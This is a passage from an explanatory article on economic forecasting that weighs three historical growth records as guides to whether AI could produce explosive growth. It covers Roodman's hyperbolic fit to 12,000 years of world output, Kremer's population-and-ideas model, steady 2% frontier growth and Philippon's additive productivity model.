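# Which historical growth trend should guide forecasts of AI-driven economic growth

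## What an outside view of economic growth is

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists commonly forecast it several decades ahead by extending a record of past growth. The choice of record matters a great deal when forecasting whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does today. World output since 10,000 BCE follows a curve that keeps getting steeper, and extending that curve gives explosive growth around the middle of this century. But income per person in the richest countries has risen by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, and extending that trend gives growth at about the same rate through 2100.

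The resulting probabilities differ enormously. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to the 12,000-year series and found a median explosion date of 2047, with a chance of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that no explosion ever comes. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a survey of experts about growth to 2100. Their answers, if read as bell curves, imply far less than a 1% chance of growth at ten times the present rate. Both men worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether economic history gives a reason to dismiss forecasts of very powerful AI this century. Roodman writes that the outcome of his extrapolation "seems crazy", and he presents it as an outside view to consider alongside other kinds of forecasts.

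### Inside views and outside views

The idea comes from a 1979 paper on intuitive prediction, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked why experts' forecasts so often err in the same direction. People planning a project tend to estimate how long each step will take and add up the estimates, without considering how long comparable projects took. The resulting date is usually too early. A forecast built from the specifics of the case was later called an "inside view", and one built from the record of similar cases an "outside view".

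Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure for bringing the neglected record in. The forecaster picks a class of similar past cases (the reference class) and finds out how their results were spread. Next comes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and a judgement of how well estimates of that sort have predicted results before. The forecaster then pulls the estimate toward the average of the class, and pulls harder the worse the predictions have been:

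corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r measures how well intuition has predicted outcomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose a team expects to finish a textbook in two years, similar textbooks took seven on average, and r is 0.2. The corrected estimate is 7 + 0.2 × (2 − 7), or six years. This method still gives some weight to the team's knowledge of its own project. Roodman stresses this point, noting that the 1979 finding was that forecasts improve when an outside view supplements an inside one. He adds that forecasters need not combine the two views by formula, since the tension between them is often what helps most.

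The first step of the procedure, choosing a class, is a weak point because any case belongs to many classes. A sixty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of sixty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which have different death rates. Statistics alone cannot settle which rate is right for this person, a difficulty that philosophers of probability call the reference class problem. Narrowing the class to people who match in every respect makes the comparison closer, but soon leaves nobody to compare with.

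The problem is worse for the world economy than for textbooks or patients, because there is only one world economy, with one history. A forecaster has to create cases by dividing that history into periods. The period from 2026 to 2100 is 74 years long, and the years since 1900 contain fewer than two separate periods of that length. The last 12,000 years contain about 160, but nearly all of them predate industry, and their population and living standards can only be estimated roughly. The forecaster has to choose between a few similar cases with good data and many dissimilar cases with poor data, and the outside view provides no rule for choosing. Someone who argues that the year 1500 is or is not relevant to 2050 has to make a claim about what causes growth, which an outside view was supposed to set aside.

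Which forecast counts as the outside view depends on the choice of reference class. Roodman calls his own extrapolation the outside view. He uses "inside view" for the forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Part of that forecast relies on specifics, such as United Nations population projections. But another part relies on the steadiness of American growth since 1820, which is also a past record, so it would be fairer to call that part an outside view from a different reference class.

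Forecasters can also adopt a reference class without deliberately choosing it. In the survey that Davidson describes, the organisers gave the experts growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent growth in the United States. They gave no information about earlier millennia and did not ask directly about explosive growth. Davidson suspects that other prompts would have led the experts to give explosive growth a higher probability, but nobody has tested this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

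### The vocabulary and the arithmetic

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, the global counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) gives the identity that GWP equals the number of people times their average income, and most of the later argument depends on it. World output can double because the population doubles while average income stays the same, or because the same number of people earn twice as much on average. Output per person doubles only in the second case, so converting a forecast of GWP into a forecast of output per person, or the reverse, requires an assumption about population.

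Economists further divide growth in output per person into frontier growth and catch-up growth. The frontier is the country or group of countries with the most advanced technology and the highest income per person, and economists usually use the United States to represent it. Frontier growth has to come largely from new technology. Catch-up growth is the extra growth that poorer countries can achieve for a time by adopting existing technology. It shrinks as they close the gap with the frontier, as it did in Japan.

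Written out, with N for population, F for income per person at the frontier and A for average income per person in the world:

GWP = N × F × (A / F)

The growth rate of a product is approximately the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so world growth is population growth, plus frontier growth, plus the growth of A / F, which measures how far the world as a whole is gaining on the frontier. Recent figures fill in the terms. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026), a regular forecast from the International Monetary Fund, includes a table of output per person, in which the IMF puts growth in 2025 at 2.5% for the world and 1.5% for the United States. Its estimate at that time for total world output was 3.4%, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). Subtraction gives the rest:

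| Component of world growth in 2025 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Population growth | 0.9 |
| Frontier growth (United States, per person) | 1.5 |
| Catch-up growth (the remainder) | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.4 |

China, at 5.2% per person, and India, at 6.7%, account for much of the catch-up. But the remainder is noisy from year to year. It also averaged 1.0 percentage points from 2008 to 2017, but it was only 0.2 in 2023 and was negative in 2019, because American income per person grew faster than the world average. The split is an accounting exercise, so a low remainder need not mean that poor countries stopped adopting technology that year.

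Splitting growth into components helps with forecasting because the components have different prospects. Catch-up growth must end once average income reaches the frontier, and population growth is already slowing. Roodman cites the United Nations' high-variant projection of 0.7% annual population growth by 2100, and average American growth per person of 1.7% a year since 1820. With no catch-up growth left, these add up to 2.4% a year, which is the basis for the forecast of 2.5% or less.

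Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. After t years at a rate g, a quantity is (1 + g)ᵗ times its starting size. Each doubling takes the same time, ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 35 years at 2% and about 23 years at 3%. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the line on the same graph bends upward. Some superexponential curves reach infinity in a finite time. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25 and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, and the curve has no value after that date. No real economy can do this, but when "explosion in 2047" describes a fitted curve, 2047 is the date at which the curve reaches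 infinity.

Davidson defines explosive growth by its speed, as GWP growth above 30% a year. The exact threshold is a convention. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used a range of 20% to 30% to define "transformative AI", meaning AI that drives growth to about ten times its current rate. Superexponential growth can still be very slow, as when the annual rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% over several centuries. An economy that grew by exactly 35% every year would be growing explosively, but only exponentially.

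Small differences in the growth rate compound into large ones. A quantity growing at 2% a year from 2026 to 2100 reaches about 4.3 times its starting size, while at 3% it reaches about 8.9 times, roughly twice as much. In this debate, 2% usually refers to income per person in the richest economies and 3% to total world output. The two figures are then compatible, because population growth and poorer countries catching up account for the difference.

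At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. It would grow 8.9-fold in a little over eight years, whereas at 3% that would take from 2026 to 2100. If 30% growth lasted that whole period, output would multiply by about 270 million, so the forecasts worth debating are about whether growth reaches 30% in any year this century, not whether it stays there.

### Three candidate trends

Most forecasts of growth to 2100 that start from history use one of three records, or a mixture of them.

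| Variable | First year of data | Shape | What it implies for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 10,000 BCE | Superexponential | Explosive growth within a few decades; the fitted curve reaches infinity before 2100 |
| Output per person at the frontier | Between 1820 and 1900, depending on the author | Exponential, about 2% a year | About 4.3 times the 2026 level; no explosive growth |
| GWP | 1900 | Roughly exponential, about 3% a year | About 8.9 times the 2026 level; no explosive growth |

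GWP appears twice in the table, with different starting dates. Moving the first year of data from 10,000 BCE to 1900 changes the forecast for 2100 from no finite value to world output about nine times today's. Switching from world output to frontier income, while keeping the starting date near 1900, changes the forecast by a factor of about two. The shape in the third column is also a choice, because more than one kind of curve usually fits the same data, and curves that agree about the past can diverge quickly when extended.

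### Growth in 2026

World growth is close to its average since 1900. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the IMF raised its forecast for the year slightly from its April estimate, to 3.1%, after growth of 3.5% in 2025. The forecast is about a tenth of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The IMF judged that the AI boom was already offsetting damage from much higher oil and gas prices. The United States and China accounted for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI-related equipment, according to the IMF.

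The same forecast for the United States is 2.3%. The latest quarterly figure is much higher, but it is an annual rate. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts growth at 4.3%, up from 2.2% the quarter before, with investment among the main causes of the acceleration. That is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, and output rose by about 1.1% over the three months. Quarterly figures are also unsteady, and the bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.4%. The measure that matters for the frontier trend is output per person, which the IMF projected in April would grow by 2.0% in the United States in 2026.

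## The accelerating curve fitted to 12,000 years of world output

In the series that Roodman assembled, world output rose from about $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 prices. The first doubling took about 6,000 years, and the latest, from 2000 to 2019, took 19. An economy that grew at one constant rate between the same endpoints would have doubled about every 780 years, which matches neither the ancient pace nor the modern one. A rising growth rate describes the series better, and the simplest way to model one is to make the rate depend on the size of the economy.

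### The hyperbolic equation

Let y be world output and g its growth rate. The equation is

g = s × y^B

where s is a constant that sets the overall pace and B is the scale effect, the exponent that controls how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, then y^B is 1 whatever the size of the economy, and growth is exponential at the rate s. If B is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. Roodman's preferred estimate is about 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, an increase of about 46%. For the growth rate itself to double, output has to rise about 3.5-fold.

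Any B above zero sends output to infinity at a finite date. To see why, note that the growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, so the equation can also take the form

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Now consider the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks toward zero as y grows without limit. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

−B × y^(−B−1) × s × y^(1+B) = −sB

The powers of y cancel and leave a constant. So y^(−B) falls along a straight line, and a line that keeps falling at a constant rate must reach zero. Starting from output y₀, it gets there after y₀^(−B) / (sB) years. Since s × y₀^B is just the current growth rate, this simplifies to

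years left = 1 / (B × g)

If an economy is growing at 3% a year and B is 0.55, the curve therefore reaches infinity in 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The table shows six doublings of output along this curve.

| Output (start = 1) | Growth rate (% a year) | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 61 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 41 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 28 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 19 |
| 16 | 13.8 | 13 |
| 32 | 20.2 | 9 |
| 64 | 29.5 | 6 |

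Each doubling of output takes a little under a third of the time remaining before the curve reaches infinity. Growth passes 30% a year six or seven years before that date, while output is still finite.

The equation is easy to check by eye, because a hyperbolic curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows the years left before the explosion. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to Roodman's paper, plots the data since 10,000 BCE this way. The data lie close to the line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples on it. But drawing the graph requires first choosing an explosion date, and Roodman took his from the statistical fit.

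### From population to output

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) first fitted this equation to population in *Doomsday*, using 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They disagreed with the usual assumption in population biology that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. They argued that animals that cannot communicate compete for food, whereas humans can form coalitions, and that a larger coalition may be better at overcoming natural hazards, so growth speeds up as numbers rise.

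Their fit put the scale effect very close to 1, so each doubling of population takes about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they put Friday, 13 November in their title, apparently as a joke. They added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, and Napoleon to within 30. But Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

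The talk of coalitions was suggestive, but it did not explain why the scale effect should be close to 1. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived the effect from two assumptions.

One comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above some level and shrinks when it is below, so a better technology makes people richer only until there are more of them. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the last. With A for technology, p for population and a for an exponent below 1,

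output = A × p^a, so income per person = A / p^(1−a)

If income per person always returns to the same level, p^(1−a) must rise in proportion to A, and population grows 1 / (1 − a) times as fast as technology. Kremer gives one-third as a generous estimate of 1 − a, the share of output that goes to land. At one-third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

The other assumption concerns ideas. One farmer's use of a plough prevents a neighbour from using it, but any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once. Economists call such goods nonrival. If each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then q × p, where q measures inventiveness per person. Combining the two assumptions gives

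population growth rate = q × p / (1 − a)

which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1. As long as income per person stays put, output is proportional to population and obeys the same equation. The mechanism is a loop in which ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates going back to 1 million BCE. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, then 0.037% until the year 1 and 0.073% from then to 1600. Over the whole record, each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and where he ended the series.

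The growth rate could also have risen because each invention makes the next one easier, regardless of how many people there are. Kremer calculated that, for this effect alone to reproduce the population record, the yearly improvement in technology would have to rise with roughly the fourth power of the existing level. He thought technology had doubled since the Second World War, which would then have raised its growth rate eightfold, but nothing like that occurred. This is a good argument against the effect being the only cause, though it doesn't rule out a combination of this effect and population growth.

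Kremer did not expect the acceleration to last. In the fuller version of his model, income per person rises slowly because population cannot keep pace with technology. At high incomes people have fewer children, so population growth slows, as it has since the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families that began in the richest countries around 1880.

### Five isolated regions

Kremer looked for places that had been out of contact with each other, because a single world history cannot show what would have happened with fewer people. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between five regions. His model implies that the regions with more land, and so presumably more people at the start, should have advanced faster. He compared them around 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas.

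| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. If technology were independent of population, Kremer notes, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

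Those odds overstate the case somewhat. A bigger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more climates to farm in, and that alone could produce the same ranking. The model also fits the population densities less well than it fits their ranking. When Kremer set the strength of the feedback to match the Old World's density in 1500, the model gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimated figure. Matching the Old World's density also required a feedback about six times as strong as the one in his own regressions on world population. He suggests that errors in the estimates for 10,000 BCE and differences in land quality may explain part of the gap. So the comparison is decent evidence that population size affected technology before 1500, but weak evidence for any particular value of B.

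### The loop with several inputs

Roodman applied the equation to output instead of population. His paper is dated June 2020, and he posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. He preferred output because he considers it a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. In the last century or so, additional production has increasingly raised living standards rather than family size, so population alone no longer tracks the size of the economy.

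The companion essay illustrates the loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, since it is like building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4, because both copies can use the new ideas. In the next generation, the economy can add four units to each input, which takes each from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36. A third generation under the same rule takes output to 1,764.

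If technology stays at one unit, the same arithmetic gives output of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. Growth accelerates when output can also improve technology, because better technology raises the output of everything else.

Roodman also analyses a formal version in which every input depends on output. Steady growth is nearly impossible in this version because the economy either decays or explodes, and tiny differences can determine which. In two simulations, he started population at 1 and the remaining inputs at either 0.03117 or 0.03107. The economy stagnated for a long time and then exploded around the year 1800 with the higher value, but never took off with the lower one. Robert Solow's standard growth model from the 1950s avoids this behaviour because it assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output.

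Growth can accelerate even if research is getting harder, because a larger economy can spend more on research, and this can outweigh the falling return on each dollar. For this to happen, the economy must be able to keep increasing all its main inputs as it grows, including its population of workers and inventors.

### Adding chance to the curve

Fitting a smooth curve treats history as a single path with errors scattered around it. A plague in 1350 is then a low data point, and the curve continues as if the plague had not happened. In an economy with this kind of feedback, the plague leaves fewer people and less output, which slows growth in the following decades and delays all later growth. A lucky invention has the opposite effect.

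Roodman's model includes random shocks in the growth process itself. Growth at every moment is the sum of three parts: one that rises with output, as in the hyperbolic equation; a small constant one for wear and forgetting; and a random one. Because growth depends on output, each shock also affects all later growth. Roodman borrowed the mathematics from finance, where analysts use it to value options on shares whose prices move unpredictably.

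To fit the model, Roodman calculates how likely each data point was, given the one before, and chooses the values of s, B and the other parameters that make the whole sequence most likely. This handles gaps of different lengths consistently, which is useful when the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine. Kremer's regressions do not, because applying a rule for growth over five years twice does not give the same rule for growth over ten. Roodman tested both methods on artificial histories in which he knew the true B. His method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.14 for Kremer's. He acknowledges that theory guaranteed this result, because his own model had generated the histories.

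The fitted model can also produce alternative histories. In one set of twenty that started from the actual output of 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, others had not exploded by 5000 CE, and the median explosion date was 1527. Chance therefore matters a great deal over 12,000 years, and Roodman had hoped it would make a future explosion merely possible.

### Data and estimates

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Roodman multiplied estimates of population and average income. For population, he used a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones up to 1400 and figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison from 1500. For income, he used Maddison's figures for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onward, and assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE. He filled the gaps in the income figures before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population.

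In the resulting series, population grows about 110-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while average income rises from $400 to $625. Most of the output series therefore tracks population, with small adjustments for income. The method for filling gaps also gets at least one episode wrong, because it shows average income falling after the Black Death, when historians think incomes in Europe rose. Because the oldest observations are more uncertain, Roodman gave them about a third of the weight of recent ones.

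He fitted the model to four versions of the data.

| First year | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

He mildly prefers the last version. Language probably emerged 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and changed how ideas spread, so data from before then may describe a different process. Yearly data since 1950 include booms and recessions that tend to reverse themselves, which can make the feedback look weaker than it is. These reasons are sensible but not compelling. Choosing between yearly and ten-yearly data moves the date by 19 or 26 years, more than the 95% margin of 16 years he gives for his preferred estimate.

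The million-year fit gives a nearly 98% chance that an economy starting from the output of 1 million BCE never takes off, so according to the model, civilisation was a fluke. Roodman considers that this fluke may have happened, since otherwise nobody would be around to fit the model, but he also says that the model is surely incomplete.

In Roodman's preferred version of the model, the chance of no explosion, starting from 2019, is 10⁻⁶⁹. In the other three versions, it ranges from about 10⁻⁴³ to 10⁻¹⁵³. The chances are this small because, once output is as large as it was in 2019, the fitted feedback is so strong compared with the fitted shocks that no plausible run of bad luck can stop the explosion. Roodman chose the form of the random part for mathematical convenience, and he warns that it may misstate how turbulent history was. The standard error of the 10⁻⁶⁹ estimate is almost fifty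 times the estimate. All of these figures assume that the model has the right form and continues to apply, so none of them gives the odds that a real economy will avoid explosive growth.

The date of 2047 also depends on a growth rate that the table does not show. With the preferred values of s and B, the equation gives growth of about 7% a year at the output of 2019, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. At 7%, the formula for the time left gives about 26 years, close to the median forecast. At the actual rate, it gives about 62 years, or a date around 2081. Under the fitted curve, the low growth of recent decades is a run of bad luck, and output should grow at the faster rate from now on.

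### Altered data and other series

Because the ancient figures are so uncertain, Roodman tested how much they affect the results. He lowered every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, which cut output in 10,000 BCE by 63% and left recent figures almost unchanged. B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way, so that the earliest output was 2.7 times as large, increased B to 0.62 and moved the median date to 2043.

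Roodman also tried a series by the economist Brad De Long, who estimated early incomes differently. De Long's series stops in 2000, so Roodman ended his own there for a fair comparison. The projected date was 2022 with De Long's data and 2031 with Roodman's.

These checks show that the result does not depend on the general level of ancient output. They are a weaker test of its pattern over time, because the first two rescale the old figures smoothly, which preserves their ups and downs. Errors that vary from century to century could still affect whether the record looks like a smooth acceleration.

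Changing the variable makes a bigger difference. For world population, B is 0.56, almost the same as for output, but the median explosion date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman attributes the delay to the worldwide fall in fertility. The date is 2028 for average world income and 2065 for income per person in France, which he uses to represent the frontier because its records go back so far. The income fits are poor, however. Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE typically explode before 6500 BCE, because an equation with one variable cannot easily produce thousands of years of flat incomes followed by a sudden rise.

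Roodman tested exponential growth by fitting a version of the model with no feedback, in which growth has a constant underlying rate, and rejected it overwhelmingly in all four samples. This shows that growth has sped up over 12,000 years, but because the test compared only two models, it cannot show that the hyperbolic equation describes the acceleration correctly. The preferred fit also fails a test of whether its errors are independent. Output was higher than expected several times in a row during the industrial revolution and lower several times in a row after 1960.

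### The objection from infinity

An equation that predicts infinite world output in 2047 is false, because output cannot be infinite. Roodman agrees with this objection. The remaining dispute is over how much of the forecast to discard.

Roodman answers that formulas often work within a range and fail outside it. Newton's physics is accurate for apples and planets but not for objects moving near the speed of light. When a formula produces an infinity, some factor that was negligible inside the range has usually become important. He suggests three such factors for economic growth.

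The simplest is the delay in building and adopting inventions. The equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads instantly around the world, which causes little error when growth is 1% a year but a large error when it is 1% an hour. With delays, output never becomes infinite, though Roodman remarks that it "could still get stupendously big".

Roodman's model holds constant the shares of output that people invest in machines, children and research. People who saw their economy doubling every few years would presumably change how much they invested and what they invested in. The model omits this response, which could slow growth or prolong it.

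The last factor is nature, which supplies limited energy and materials for production. Roodman added a stock of natural resources to his simulation, one that replenishes itself slowly and that production depletes. Growth still accelerated, and it took off about a thousand years sooner because resources had been building up. But the boom then used up the resources, and output collapsed to almost nothing. Roodman does not offer this as a forecast. The simulation shows that a model can have accelerating growth for thousands of years without output ever reaching infinity, so the impossibility of infinite output does not refute accelerating growth in general.

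This reply works better for some forecasts than for others. In the preferred fit, growth passes 30% a year when world output is roughly 13 times its 2019 level. An economy growing at a steady 3% would be that large in under 90 years, and few economists would call that physically impossible. The absurdity of infinite output is therefore a reason to ignore the exact date of the explosion and anything the curve implies about the last few years before it, but not to reject a forecast of 30% growth.

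Exponential growth also becomes absurd if extended far enough, but only after centuries. The hyperbolic equation breaks down much sooner, and Solow pointed out that passing every limit soon is quite different from passing every limit eventually. The early breakdown makes it much more important to know the range over which the equation holds, which can't be determined from the equation itself. That range might extend to growth of 30% a year or more, or it might have ended when larger output stopped leading to larger families.

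## Steady growth of about two percent per person in the richest economies

Growth in American income per person has barely accelerated since the late nineteenth century. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) puts income per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars, nearly a 17-fold increase. On a logarithmic graph, income follows a nearly straight line that rises by about 2% a year. Electric power, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during this period without changing the growth rate much.

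| Period | Growth of US income per person (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03 |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 |

These rates differ little from each other compared with how far they are from the accelerating curve, which implies growth of about 7% a year in world output by 2019. The differences still matter over a century, in which growth of 1.76% a year multiplies income by 5.7 and growth of 2.23% multiplies it by 9.1.

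The Great Depression is the only interruption that stands out on the graph. Income per person fell by nearly 20% in four years, but by 1939 it was passing its previous peak. Jones's figures imply average growth of about 2.4% a year from 1929 to 1950, slightly above the long-run rate.

The averages depend on where the periods begin and end. Jones measures from one business-cycle peak to another where he can, so that a slump at either end does not distort the result. The trend looks less steady with other dates. *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth* gives 1.57% a year for 1860 to 1930, 3.04% for 1930 to 1970 and 1.94% for 1970 to 2012. The middle figure is high partly because the economy was already in a slump in 1930. The same notes put growth from 1790 to 1840 at only 0.95% a year, so the 2% trend does not go back to the founding of the United States.

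Economists pay so much attention to one country because they treat growth at the frontier as the long-run limit on growth everywhere else. Once a poorer country has caught up, its income can rise only as fast as new technology appears. If every country catches up, income per person worldwide will grow at the frontier's rate.

The United States was not always the economy at the frontier. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) uses British data for the frontier before 1900. Some American growth in the late nineteenth century was therefore catch-up growth, and a strict measure of frontier growth would switch from Britain to the United States.

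### Britain, France and the recent slowdown

Davidson notes that the trend is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole. In Angus Maddison's estimates, British income per person grew by about 1.0% a year from 1870 to 1913, 0.9% from 1913 to 1950 and 2.4% from 1950 to 1973, while French income per person grew by about 1.5%, 1.1% and 4.0%. Postwar reconstruction and the adoption of American methods explain much of the French boom, but not why Britain, the leading economy in 1870, then grew at half the American trend rate for decades. Anyone who had used Britain to represent the frontier in 1913 would have found a trend of about 1%.

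In 1995, the economists Dan Ben-David and David Papell tested long national records for breaks in growth. In most of the countries they studied, several decades of fairly steady growth ended in a sudden drop in output, typically around a world war or the Depression, and growth afterwards was faster than before. Growth in the United States has been unusually steady. This may partly be a selection effect, since a country that grows without long setbacks is more likely to end up as the frontier economy.

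American growth has also been slower since the early 2000s. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that output per hour worked grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown 1.6% a year since then. Jones had already found slow growth in hourly output from 2007 to 2013. He attributes much of it to the financial crisis but adds that some economists date the productivity slowdown to 2003.

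Part of the slowdown could be measurement error. When firms spend heavily on developing software and reorganising around it, official statistics may miss some of what they are building. A 2026 paper in the International Productivity Monitor estimates that the statistics could therefore understate American productivity growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year. An error of that size would be more than twice the slowdown in the growth of hourly output, which would imply that productivity growth had risen. The effect was much smaller in Europe and Japan.

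### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon has a different explanation, which is that economists have been comparing productivity with the wrong kind of curve. He studies total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Economists usually calculate it from an equation such as

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

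where K is capital, L is hours worked, α is about one-third and A is TFP. Since A is whatever the measured inputs leave unexplained, it includes technology, but also better management and, in some versions, better education. Jones attributes 2.0 of the 2.5 percentage points of annual growth in American hourly output from 1948 to 2013 to TFP, so its future matters a great deal to any forecast of the frontier.

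Most growth models assume that TFP rises by a constant percentage. Philippon proposes that it rises by a constant amount:

- exponential growth: next year's A = A × (1 + g)
- additive growth: next year's A = A + b

With American TFP set to 1 in 1947, he finds that b is about 0.0245, which is growth of 2.45% in the first year. By 1987 TFP has roughly doubled, so the same increase is growth of only about 1.2%, and by 2007 it is about 1%. On this account, the growth rate has fallen only because a roughly constant yearly increase is added to a larger base.

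The two curves look almost identical over a few decades, so Philippon compares their forecasts. He fits each to the years 1947 to 1983 and extends it to 2019. The additive line stays close to actual TFP, while the exponential curve ends up far above it. In a longer test that begins in 1890 and updates the estimated trend each year, he forecasts American TFP 10 and 20 years ahead, and the exponential model's errors are about 25% to 40% larger than the additive model's. The additive model also does better in each of the 23 countries in his main dataset.

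If TFP follows a straight line, income per person rises by a larger amount each year, because better technology makes it worthwhile to install more capital, which raises output further. But these yearly gains grow more slowly than income itself, so the percentage growth rate gradually falls toward zero. Philippon's additive forecast, with population held constant, puts output in 2060 at 1.59 times its 2020 level, compared with about 2 times in the exponential forecast. Extending the additive calculation to 2100 gives income of roughly 2.1 times its 2026 level, about half of what steady 2% growth would produce. Growth would by then be below 1% a year.

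The statistical case is weaker than these forecasts suggest. *Report likelihood ratios*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, recalculates how much more probable the American data since 1954 are under additive growth than under exponential growth. The simplest comparison favours additive growth by a factor of about 50. However, year-to-year swings in the growth rate have become smaller since the 1950s, and an additive model reproduces this automatically, because a shock of fixed size is a smaller percentage of a larger total. When both models allow for shrinking swings, the factor drops to 1.56, so someone who started out undecided would give additive growth a probability of 61%. The post also finds that exponential growth fits British data since the thirteenth century far better when both models have breaks in the same years, though its author warns that the fitting procedure may have failed.

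Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) have since run a more formal test in *Is Growth Additive?*, letting the trend drift over time in both models and scoring their ten-year forecasts. (Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) Data up to 1960 hardly distinguish the models, but with data up to 2022 the probability of additive growth is close to 1, even starting from a strong belief in exponential growth. They also find that professional forecasters' predictions of productivity are closer to the additive model. In their main specification, shocks have a fixed size in the additive model and a fixed percentage size in the exponential one, so the additive model may still do better partly because swings in productivity have shrunk in percentage terms. In a later version, they make their strongest claim only for the United States and describe other countries' records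 as consistent with it.

The yearly increase in TFP has not been constant over modern history either. Philippon finds one break in the American record, around 1930, which he links to the widespread use of electricity. In British income per person, he finds breaks between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. With American TFP set to 1 in 1890, Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly increase rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. The additive model therefore forecasts slowing growth only as long as no new break occurs, and it cannot predict when one will.

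### Why a constant rate is hard to explain

Whether growth comes out constant, falling or explosive depends on how new ideas build on old ones. A common equation for technology is

yearly increase in A = θ × R × A^φ

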